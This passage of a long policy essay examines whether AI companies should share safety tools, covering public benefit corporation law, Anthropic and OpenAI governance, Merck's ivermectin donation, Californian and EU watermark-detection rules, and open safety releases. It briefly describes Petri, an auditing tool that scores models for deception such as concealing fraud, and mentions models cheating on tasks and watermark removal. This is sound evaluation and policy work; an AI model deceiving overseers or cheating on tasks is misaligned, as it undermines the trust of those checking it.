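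A suit against the directors would probably still lose. Section 365(b) treats directors as having done their duty if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the matter, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Court of Chancery applied this safe harbour in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on July 29, 2026. MPower Financing, the company in that case, is a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. It was about to run short of cash, and a committee of its directors accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. The lenders could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Other shareholders complained that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

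The court held that the *Revlon* rule does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, since they cannot both maximise the price and balance it against other interests. It left open whether courts might apply a modified form of close scrutiny in such cases. The plaintiffs lost because they had challenged only the search for a better price. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that they had to allege that the committee failed to inform itself about all three interests that section 365 protects. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) concludes that the safe harbour works like a statutory business judgment rule.

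A board that gives its filter away can therefore expect to defeat lawsuits from shareholders who wanted the revenue. The same protection covers a board that keeps the filter secret after studying and weighing what it would do for the public. Even directors who got the balance wrong would seldom owe damages. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A company can then protect them from damages with a standard clause in its certificate.

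The statute also requires the company to report to its shareholders, at least every two years, on the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, and how far the company has succeeded. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, and the company need not publish the report unless its own rules require it. This is a weak constraint, but a board could strengthen it by making it an objective to offer the company's safety filters to rivals. The company would then have to give shareholders facts about whether it had done so.

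### Anthropic's purpose and its directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, states the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company's first certificate of incorporation, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). Neither wording mentions sharing safety tools with competitors, though either could support it.

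Either could also support secrecy. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the founders' belief that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that view, a filter that wins customers helps the mission by keeping a careful company ahead. This argument is serious because a company needs customers to have influence, but it would justify keeping anything profitable. A director who relies on it should be able to say how much the filter adds to the company's lead, and why that lead protects more people than putting the filter in rivals' models would.

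At Anthropic, the board could decide to share a safety tool, and the company has set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps choose the board. The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic's success. Through a special share, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, kept this arrangement. However, the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself, as Ortutay (2026) explains for the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those seats through a special share of their own. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to consent.

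If the three directors elected by the trust alone wanted to share a filter and the founders' three did not, the jointly chosen director would decide. The trust could not simply order the release. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, concludes from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. So the founders' opinion of the filter would matter more than the trust's.

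The filing also helps show how much commercial sacrifice investors should expect. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, which include AI's "existential risks to humanity" and the difficulty shareholders may have in replacing directors. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, it will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will slow its development only if the whole industry does so. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. A company that expects this has a strong motive to keep whatever gives it an advantage.

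Investors may add to that pressure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value the shares less because of the company's legal form. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. The same test applies to a decision to give a filter away. Yet Ortutay reports that the company has already pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Even at the very low valuation used above, that stock is worth more than $4 billion, far more than the $11 million cost of the poison filter.

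### OpenAI's foundation and its charter

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had negotiated terms for the conversion. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues.

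On paper, this rule restricts OpenAI's directors more than Anthropic's, who may always consider profit. If sharing a filter counts as a safety issue, OpenAI's board could not lawfully withhold the filter to protect revenue. OpenAI could answer that the rule concerns the safety of its own technology, and that supplying tools to competitors is an ordinary commercial matter. A court would have to choose between these readings.

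Enforcement is also formally stronger at OpenAI. The Foundation owns far more than the 2% that section 367 requires for a lawsuit, and the attorneys general can act against a charity that neglects its purpose, so the public has a representative that it lacks at Anthropic. But in October 2025 nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the corporation, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The Foundation's charitable budget also depends on the value of its shares. Anthropic's trust has less power, but its trustees gain nothing when the company keeps a profitable tool to itself.

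In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected that it would publish less of its research in general and that sharing safety research would become more important.

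A rival could hardly enforce this promise. OpenAI would judge whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI, and the details would depend on an agreement that nobody has written. The promise also suits safety tools poorly, because it applies to a leader that OpenAI trusts, while a filter does the most good in a careless company's model. The line on safety research is more relevant here. OpenAI wrote that line four years before it built a watermark, which it then left unused.

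OpenAI's history is also a warning to directors who would put the mission above everything else. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In a paper on people appointed to guard a company's mission, reported by Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's guardians put investors at risk and also defeated their own purpose, since Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. One episode cannot settle whether such guardians work, and an advocate of them could conclude that they need more secure powers. Either way, a board's legal freedom to give away a valuable tool has little practical effect if investors and employees can undo the decision.

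### Moral arguments for sharing and for secrecy

The law leaves both companies largely free to share or withhold, so their directors need some other basis for the choice. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known answer in a 1970 essay in the New York Times Magazine. He argued that managers are employees of the shareholders and should make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, a manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the proceeds, without being elected to do either. On this view, shareholders who care about poisonings can give their dividends to a charity.

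In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales identified a weakness in the argument that shareholders can use their dividends to address harms themselves. A company can often prevent a harm for far less money than its shareholders can. No charity can buy a filter that its owner refuses to sell, so shareholders who want fewer poisonings may prefer the filter's release to the money. A follower of Friedman can reply that the shareholders should then vote for the release, because managers will otherwise guess at shareholders' wishes and assume they match their own. That objection is fair, but it is weaker at a public benefit corporation. Friedman himself accepted that owners may found a corporation for a purpose other than profit, and Anthropic stated its purpose on the front page of its prospectus.

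Stakeholder theory, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman developed from 1984, rejects the idea that managers work for shareholders alone. Employees, customers and neighbours also contribute to a company or bear its risks, so managers should run it for their benefit too. Critics object that this leaves managers accountable to no one, because almost any decision serves some group's interest. The section 365 safe harbour illustrates their point well. The theory's defenders reply that people balance competing claims all the time, and that in many cases one claim is clearly strong enough to settle the matter without a formula. The theory is harder to apply to safety filters, because the people they would protect are mostly another company's customers. Freeman's broad definition of a stakeholder covers anyone a company's actions affect, but it is debatable whether a company affects people by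 declining to help their supplier.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets companies compete for profit because competitive markets tend to use resources efficiently. Companies should therefore not profit from market failures, such as pollution that harms others or defects that buyers cannot see, even where the law permits it. Under this "market failures approach", a company may use the filter to win customers, because competition is meant to reward safer products. It would be wrong, however, to hide the filter's error rate from buyers or to lobby against a rule that made every company screen dangerous requests. If a rival's unfiltered model harms others, Heath's approach makes the rival responsible for fixing it, by building a filter or buying one, because the rival's own product causes the harm.

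Many people will find that answer inadequate if the rival does nothing and people die. Heath can reply that he is describing the special duties of business, and that the people who run a business still have general moral duties. One is the duty of easy rescue, which is to prevent a very serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer compared failing to give famine relief with walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond to avoid muddying one's clothes. Singer drew demanding conclusions from the example, but most people accept at least this modest duty.

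A passer-by who wades into a pond to save a drowning child ruins their own clothes, but directors who share a safety tool do so at shareholders' expense. An AI company may also face a new case every week, and many small expenses could add up to a large one. The best reply is to cap total spending, for instance at a fixed share of profit, rather than drop the duty. The owner of the only working filter is also more like a lone bystander than someone reading about a famine is, because nobody else can act in time.

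The remaining argument for secrecy is free-riding. If companies have to give good tools away, nobody may pay to develop the next one. This argument is sound, but it is stronger for some tools than others. A company that needs a safety filter for its own model will build one even if it has to share it. It may also spend the profits from secrecy on chips or marketing rather than safety. A defender of secrecy can answer that investors fund safety work for its total return, however the company spends the profits. But a law that paid the developer could provide that return without secrecy.

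### Merck's gift of ivermectin

Merck, an American drug company, faced a version of this choice in the 1980s. Its drug ivermectin, which killed parasites in livestock, was a great commercial success. William Campbell, one of the Merck scientists behind it, suggested that it might also work against river blindness, a disease that biting flies spread along rivers, mainly in Africa. Trials in people began in 1981 and went well. About 18 million people had the infection, but hardly any of them could pay for the drug. Merck looked for governments and international agencies to buy it for them and found none.

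In October 1987 Merck's chief executive, Roy Vagelos, announced that the company would give away ivermectin, its drug for river blindness, as much as people needed for as long as they needed it. The programme still runs, and by early 2025 the World Health Organization had verified that Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Guatemala and Niger had eliminated the disease.

Merck was an ordinary company and needed no special legal form to make the donation. It earned about $900 million in 1987 and could afford it. Vagelos later said that the donation had helped Merck recruit scientists for years, a kind of benefit that satisfies the business judgment rule. It might also have satisfied Friedman, who did not object to good works that paid for themselves. Anyone who believes in a duty of easy rescue would say that Merck was obliged to make the donation.

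Some people at Merck had feared that a free drug would discourage research into tropical diseases, because other companies would expect pressure to donate their discoveries too. The worst they feared did not happen. In 1998 the company now called GSK began donating a second drug for use alongside ivermectin against another parasitic disease. But we can't know whether the free drug discouraged other research, because nobody can count the projects that companies never started.

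The comparison with a safety filter fails when the filter goes to competitors. Merck spent money making and shipping the ivermectin tablets it donated, but it lost almost no sales, because the patients could never have been customers and it kept selling the drug to farmers. An AI company that gives its filter to rivals helps businesses that compete for its customers. Merck also kept control of the product it gave away, which is closer to offering a filter as a service than to publishing its code. An AI company could do much the same by screening requests free for small developers and public bodies that would never have paid.

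### One filter at different costs

Suppose a company earns $3 billion a year and owns a filter that would prevent 50 deaths a year if its rivals used it. Sharing it costs $1 million a year in engineers' time and lost sales, or $20,000 for each death prevented. When American government agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at more than $10 million. The table shows what each moral position implies in this case and in two variations.

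| Position | Costs $1 million, prevents 50 deaths | Costs $1 billion, prevents 50 deaths | Costs $1 million, prevents a minor nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Share if it pays in the long run or shareholders agree | Keep, unless shareholders vote to share | Keep, unless sharing pays |
| Stakeholder theory | Share | Unclear, perhaps license for a fee | Either |
| Heath | May keep, but must be honest about error rates | The same | The same |
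| Easy rescue | Share | No duty to give it away | No duty |
| Secrecy pays for the next tool | Share, since little incentive is lost | Keep or sell | Either |

A board that withheld the cheap, life-saving filter could not credibly blame its shareholders. Only Heath's approach clearly lets the company refuse to share it, and a director who follows Heath must still consider a general duty of rescue. A director who follows Friedman needs a business reason to share it, but $1 million is about 0.03% of profit, and the gift might repay that by attracting one good researcher.

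Raising the cost to $1 billion changes most of the answers. Giving up a third of a year's profit is not an easy rescue, and few investors would fund the next filter after such a loss. The company would lose $20 million for each death prevented, which is poor value by the agencies' standard, but this overstates the loss to society because most of the lost business would go to rivals. If the rivals gained $900 million, they could pay all of it to the filter's owner and be no worse off. Society would then have to find only the other $100 million, or $2 million for each death prevented, which is well within what the agencies would spend.

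If the number of deaths were also higher, several positions would again lead to the same conclusion. If the $1 billion filter prevented 100,000 deaths a year, both Singer's more demanding principle and any plausible weighing of stakeholders' interests would require the company to share it. Friedman's follower might agree, because a company that let a disaster of that size happen could expect legislators to take the filter, and perhaps much else, on worse terms.

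## Californian and European rules that require free detection tools

A statute can require a company to offer a safety tool that its directors could otherwise lawfully withhold. Two laws that took effect on August 2, 2026, one in California and one in the European Union, require companies to mark what their AI systems generate and to make the marks detectable. Under both laws, the owner of a detection tool must give others access to it but need not publish how it works.

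### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, was originally due to take effect on January 1, 2026. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed it to August 2, partly to match the European date, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). At first the act covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users.

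Those providers had to put a hidden mark, which the act calls a latent disclosure, in every image, video or audio clip their systems created. The mark had to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It also had to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

Providers also had to offer a free public detector. Anyone could upload a file or paste a link to find out whether that provider's system had created or altered the material, and other software could query the detector automatically. The detector had to report what it found about the system but withhold anything that could identify the user. A provider could limit access only in response to demonstrable risks to its system's security or integrity.

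The act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio, as TechInformed explains. OpenAI can therefore comply in California without marking ChatGPT's text.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, but Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot. If prosecutors counted one violation a day, a company that never launched a detector would owe about $1.8 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. The act does not clearly settle whether a court could count every unmarked image separately, which would make the total far higher.

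Under the act, a provider that licensed its system to another company also had to require, by contract, that the licensee keep the system's ability to mark its output. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled the marking, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. Without such a rule, a provider could mark the output of its own products and earn money from partners that sold an unmarked version.

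### The rewrite of September 2026

Less than two months after the act took effect, California rewrote much of it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new law, SB 1000, which took effect immediately on September 30. SB 1000 removed the one-million-user threshold, so the act now covers every generative AI system publicly accessible in the state, with a few exemptions.

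SB 1000 also renamed the detector a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool looks for marks that its provider added, rather than judging whether a picture looks artificial. Providers may now limit access to prevent malicious use, and they no longer have to offer users a visible label. The hidden marks must comply with widely recognised industry standards or work alongside them.

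A provider can now meet its duty with another company's tool, which matters more since the threshold disappeared. A two-person start-up would struggle to develop its own watermark and run a detector for it, but it can use another company's. The owner of a good marking method therefore gains potential customers, and the law lets it charge them as long as the public can check images for free.

The rule for licensees is now more gradual. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or notify it of the breach. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system, and must report which it did. If it does neither or fails to report, the provider must inform the attorney general. Providers do not have to monitor their licensees, so a provider that doesn't check whether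 the marking has been disabled may never have to act.

From January 1, 2027, under AB 853, websites that offer AI models for download also may not knowingly offer a system that does not mark its output, and large online platforms may not knowingly strip standard marks from what people post. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures signed on September 30.

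### The European duty and its voluntary code

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of any size to ensure that the audio, images, video and text their AI systems generate are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 that year to comply. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

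The article does not specify who must be able to detect the marks or at what price, but the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does. The EU's AI Office appointed six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, to lead the drafting, and the final version came out on June 10, 2026.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey Article 50 either way. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says that signing adds no obligations beyond the act and that enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that does not sign, unlike a signatory, could try to show that it meets Article 50 in some other way, perhaps even with a detector it charges people to use.

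Signatories generally have to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content) and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Passages of up to 200 tokens do not need one.

The detector must be free, with one exception. If a provider has fewer than a million monthly users and its detector is expensive to run, it may charge someone who makes an unreasonably large number of requests. The fee must be fair and proportionate to the running costs, and the provider may never charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society organisations.

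The code treats text differently because text watermarks are less reliable. A signatory may restrict its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, but only until better methods become established. OpenAI's policy of approving users of the textGrain detector case by case resembles this arrangement. The experts who must be able to get access include educational organisations but not students. A university could therefore check a student's essay with a tool that the student cannot use to contest the result. The code partly remedies this by requiring detectors to provide a digitally signed record of each result on request, and the student could ask the university to produce that record.

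### One image under both laws

The Californian and European rules overlap by design. The three experts who led the European code's work on marking say that the Californian act helped them define their rules (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). A company can therefore build one system for both.

Suppose someone in Sacramento uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge, and a stranger in Lyon later sees it online. When the generator makes the picture, it computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the hash with a private key and stores the signature in the metadata. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but that key cannot be used to forge a new signature. The company can therefore let the public verify its metadata without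 revealing a secret.

The generator also adds a watermark by making tiny changes to the pixels. As with Aaronson's text watermark, the detector often needs the same secret key as the generator. Anyone who had the key could forge the mark or learn how to remove it, so the company has a good reason to run the detector on its own servers. Both laws allow this. The European code lets a signatory publish a specification, release detection software or run an online service.

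The user in Sacramento posts a screenshot of the picture instead of the original file. The screenshot has lost the metadata, but the watermark may survive. If it does, the stranger can upload the screenshot to the company's detector and learn that the company's system made or altered the picture. Under the code, the detector must also show, where feasible, whether it relied on metadata or a watermark, and the company must delete the upload as soon as the check is complete.

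| Who | What they can learn | What the company can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger in Lyon | Whether this company's system made or altered the picture, and details such as the date if the mark still carries them | The user's identity, the prompt, and how the watermark works |
| Rival companies | The same, plus how well the detector performs on images they submit | The watermark's method and key |
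| California's attorney general | Whether the detector exists and works, and more if a lawsuit requires it | The method and key, unless a court orders otherwise |
| European regulators | On a reasoned request, a high-level account of compliance and access to the marking and detection systems | Any trade secrets they see, which they must keep confidential |

If a company closes down or stops offering its own detector without a replacement, the code also requires it to give the detector to European regulators, under confidentiality and security safeguards, so that they can still check old material. Otherwise, one company's bankruptcy could make the marks on millions of images unreadable.

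### Which tools a rule like this can cover

The design avoids much of the conflict between sharing a tool and paying for its development. A company keeps its keys and its method, and rivals may have to pay to use its watermark. Rivals must also mark their own output, which reduces the kind of commercial risk that OpenAI found in its 2023 survey.

The rule works because legislators can describe the detector's function in a sentence. It must tell people whether a particular company's system made or altered a file. Officials can test it by generating an image and uploading it. The filter for poison recipes described earlier would be harder to regulate this way, because the law would first have to define a dangerous request, and people disagree about borderline cases. Free public access would also help attackers probe the filter.

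Even for marking, the two legislatures disagreed about how mature a technology must be before the law requires it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for state legislators, describes watermarking as in its infancy and says it is far less clear how to mark text than images and video. California left text out, while the EU included it and allows limits in its code on who may use the detector. The European approach gives companies a reason to improve text watermarks, but it also puts a less reliable tool into use sooner.

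A requirement to provide a tool does not ensure that companies share the best one. Article 50 measures a company's methods against the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. If one company secretly develops a watermark that survives screenshots much better than the others, that standard may not change, because nobody else knows the method exists. Rivals can keep using weaker marks, and the inventor can keep its advantage. Publishing the method may raise the legal standard for every company, including the inventor. The code encourages companies to share methods but does not require it.

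The largest practical weakness is that each detector mainly recognises its own company's marks. Someone checking a picture has to guess which company's tool made it or try one detector after another. If none of them finds a mark, the picture may still be artificial, because somebody may have removed the mark or used a downloaded model with the marking switched off. For models under open-source licences, the code only calls for signatories to warn users against removing metadata marks.

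Checking with many detectors also multiplies mistakes. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged one unmarked image in a thousand, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of them would flag a genuine photograph would be

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

The code therefore requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They can adopt a common way of sending queries to the right detector, run a shared detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in each image to show which detector to use, or propose something equally good. The signpost reveals the least about the watermark itself and spares people from running every detector. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the second draft of the code required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, but the final version made it one of these options.

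A watermark can also mislead when the detector works perfectly. The Californian committee's analysis describes how someone can feed a real photograph into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark. A politician could then use the watermark to discredit the photograph. SB 1000 exempts minor changes such as cropping and colour correction, which protects photographers who use AI for simple edits, but it will not stop someone from deliberately watermarking a real photograph.

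### Early compliance and objections

Early reports suggest that some companies missed California's deadline. *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026), published in Compliance Week, describes an investigation by the news outlet The Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS, which found that several platforms did not yet have detectors. Meta and Google did not answer when Piedmont Exedra asked whether they were complying, but their failure to answer is not evidence of a violation. The investigation dates from the act's first weeks and covers only the larger providers, so it cannot show how many of the smaller companies that SB 1000 added have a working tool.

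Europe's transition period ended only on December 2, 2026, too recently for much evidence of compliance. Mistral described its text watermark that day, so the deadline seems to have influenced the company, as the law had earlier influenced OpenAI and Anthropic.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, supported SB 1000 but asked for three changes in June 2026. It wanted an exemption for systems sold to businesses, arguing that providers cannot control what their customers generate. It also wanted permission to use more operational data to improve the detectors, and it objected to making developers police their licensees. The final law partly met the last objection by giving licensees their own duties and exempting providers from monitoring them. It still limits the use of personal information to what is strictly necessary for compliance.

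Other groups objected for different reasons. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy opposed the removal of visible labels, which it considered the easiest way for consumers to recognise AI-generated material. The bill's author replied, in effect, that such labels lead people to trust anything unlabelled. Disability Rights California pointed out that people who cannot speak may use an AI voice to say their own words, and that marking the audio as AI-generated could make those words seem fake and reveal a disability. Until 2029, the final law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology.

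None of the objections in the committee's analysis concerned trade secrets. By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI went to court over a Californian law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Companies had less reason to object to the detection rules on trade secret grounds, because those rules let them keep their methods and keys secret.

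## Unpublished safety research and exchange between rival companies

The Californian and European rules cover only tools that mark and detect AI-generated material. For most other safety work, such as filters, tests and studies of how models misbehave, each company decides what to share. Outsiders cannot count unpublished research, so they have to estimate how much there is from what employees say, what reporters learn about company policies, and how companies in similar industries behave.

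### Evidence of safety hoarding

The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial reasons. Its author, then in the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, was confident that leading AI companies keep some safety research private, but much less confident about why.

Some of the motives it proposes concern competition. A company may want business customers to regard it as the only safe supplier. It may keep secret a technique that stops models from cheating on their tasks, because it also makes the company's model more useful. Or it may expect stricter laws and want to be the first company able to comply. Other motives have more to do with avoiding embarrassment. A company that publishes a safety technique but finds it too expensive to use invites criticism, and a paper that describes a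 danger without a solution can alarm the public.

A company has reason to withhold methods that work so that competitors can't use them, and to withhold bad news about its models to avoid embarrassment. Paying companies to share their tools might get them to release the methods, but would do little to get them to disclose the bad news.

The essay also gives innocent reasons for not publishing and accepts that they may account for most unpublished work. Researchers lack the time to write everything up, and many improvements are useful but too small for a paper. Companies may hold back dual-use findings. They may also worry that future models will learn to misbehave from papers about misbehaviour, since developers train models on text from the web.

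The evidence about motives is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work, which in his experience dealt mainly with practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had published most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to several projects that drew attention to such risks. All three could be right, since they had seen different projects. Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author, more than a year apart, that staff were largely free to publish but weighed the benefits against the effort.

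A handful of accounts, some anonymous, cannot establish what share of safety research stays private, or whether that share is higher than for other research. The essay suggests tracking how many safety papers each company publishes over time. That could reveal a decline, but a company might publish less because it did less research. The essay also suggests letting outside auditors see all of a company's safety research in confidence, which would work better.

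Reporting on Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is firmer evidence because it describes a policy. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists when it reported new publication restrictions in April 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now giving away its research on the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots.

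Most of this concerned commercial research rather than safety. The exception is in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which says DeepMind held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A short delay in publishing can protect users if the affected company uses the time to fix the flaw, and a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that DeepMind does publish security flaws after such a delay. But if a paper stays private because it makes Google's model look bad, customers cannot take the weakness into account when they choose a model.

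Restricting publication can also lead a company to lose staff. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly twelve. Zeki, the company that compiled the figures, suggested that the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The timing alone cannot prove this, because rivals were also offering very high pay.

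### Crash data at self-driving car companies

Companies that develop self-driving cars face a similar choice about their records of crashes and near-crashes. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with such records, each from a different organisation. In interviews of 50 to 90 minutes, conducted in 2023, the researchers asked how people handled the data, what they thought about sharing it and what they would like to change. They then sorted the answers into themes.

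The interviewees agreed that sharing data would be useful. One complained that many companies' cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. But the interviewees feared that shared data would reveal how their companies designed cars. The researchers concluded that privacy was not the main obstacle and might even be an excuse, because most of the companies already blurred people's faces.

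They said a rival could use the data to learn how a company defines a dangerous event, how it builds its machine learning systems, where its cars tend to fail, and who might be legally liable for a crash. For example, one team treated a person on the ground as a sign of a serious collision, because a cyclist or motorcyclist hit by a car usually ends up lying on the road. A rival that received the team's selected recordings could work out that rule without doing the analysis itself.

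Finding the dangerous moments in large amounts of ordinary driving data is also expensive. One interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data. No interviewee reported using safety-critical data from outside their company to design cars. Interviewees believed that their companies led in different areas, which suggests that each could have learned something from an exchange, but they saw those leads as a reason to keep the data private.

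The study is good evidence of what twelve specialists believed, but not of what sharing would cost a company. Because companies guard their intellectual property, the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and these people may have been unusually open. All twelve gave a Western viewpoint, and three had academic affiliations. They described their employers' attitudes but had not necessarily made the decisions themselves. The researchers did not observe the participants' work or test whether a company that shared data lost sales.

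The study is most relevant to AI companies' records of failures. A collection of requests that got past a poison filter would show a competitor where the filter is weak and what its owner counts as dangerous, and it would have taken months to assemble. The study is less relevant to finished tools, which a rival can often use without learning how their owner built them.

The two industries also differ in how much they compete on safety. Regulators and passengers want evidence that a self-driving car is safe before it goes on the road, whereas AI companies sold chatbots to hundreds of millions of people without comparable proof. AI companies may therefore have had less reason to keep safety knowledge secret. They would have more reason to do so if customers or the law demanded more proof of safety.

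Sandhaus and colleagues propose ways for companies to share what they have learned without handing over recordings. For instance, companies could describe dangerous situations in a common simulator and test every company's software on them. An AI company could similarly add its hardest test questions to a shared test while keeping its filter and its users' conversations private.

### Safety tools released openly

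AI companies have also given away safety tools that work with competitors' models. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that checks whether a user's request or a chatbot's answer falls into a prohibited category, such as violence or help with crime. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which also classifies text but lets its user write the rules. A games company, for example, could give it a policy on cheating and get back a classification with an explanation.

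Anthropic released Petri the same month. The user describes something to investigate, such as whether a model will help conceal fraud. One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the people and software in it, while the model under test responds. A third model then reads the conversation and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, including competitors' products.

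| Tool | What the company released | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Weights, the categories and a paper on the method | The labelled training examples |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Weights in two sizes and a technical report | The training data, and the internal tool on which OpenAI based it |
| Petri | Code, scoring instructions and 111 starting scenarios | The AI models that act as auditor and judge, which users must supply |

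Anthropic and OpenAI licensed their tools for anyone to use and alter, including commercially. But Meta's original licence for Llama Guard required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including its largest rivals, to ask permission before using it.

Llama Guard also shows how one company's openness can help another. In 2022, Anthropic published a collection of people's attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Meta's researchers took prompts from this collection and generated answers with one of Meta's own models, and Meta's testers labelled the results. Meta did not publish the resulting training set of about 14,000 prompts and answers.

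Companies share some of their safety tools, but none of these releases required much sacrifice. Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard make it easier for businesses to adopt Meta's and OpenAI's free models, and people who run Petri often pay Anthropic for the models it needs. Releasing a filter that protects its most powerful commercial model would be a stronger test of a company's willingness to share. Anthropic published a paper in 2025 on how it trains such filters against requests for help with weapons, but it did not release the filters. Competitors could learn the method but had to build their own filters, and attackers could not practise on Anthropic's.

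### Accidents that hurt every company

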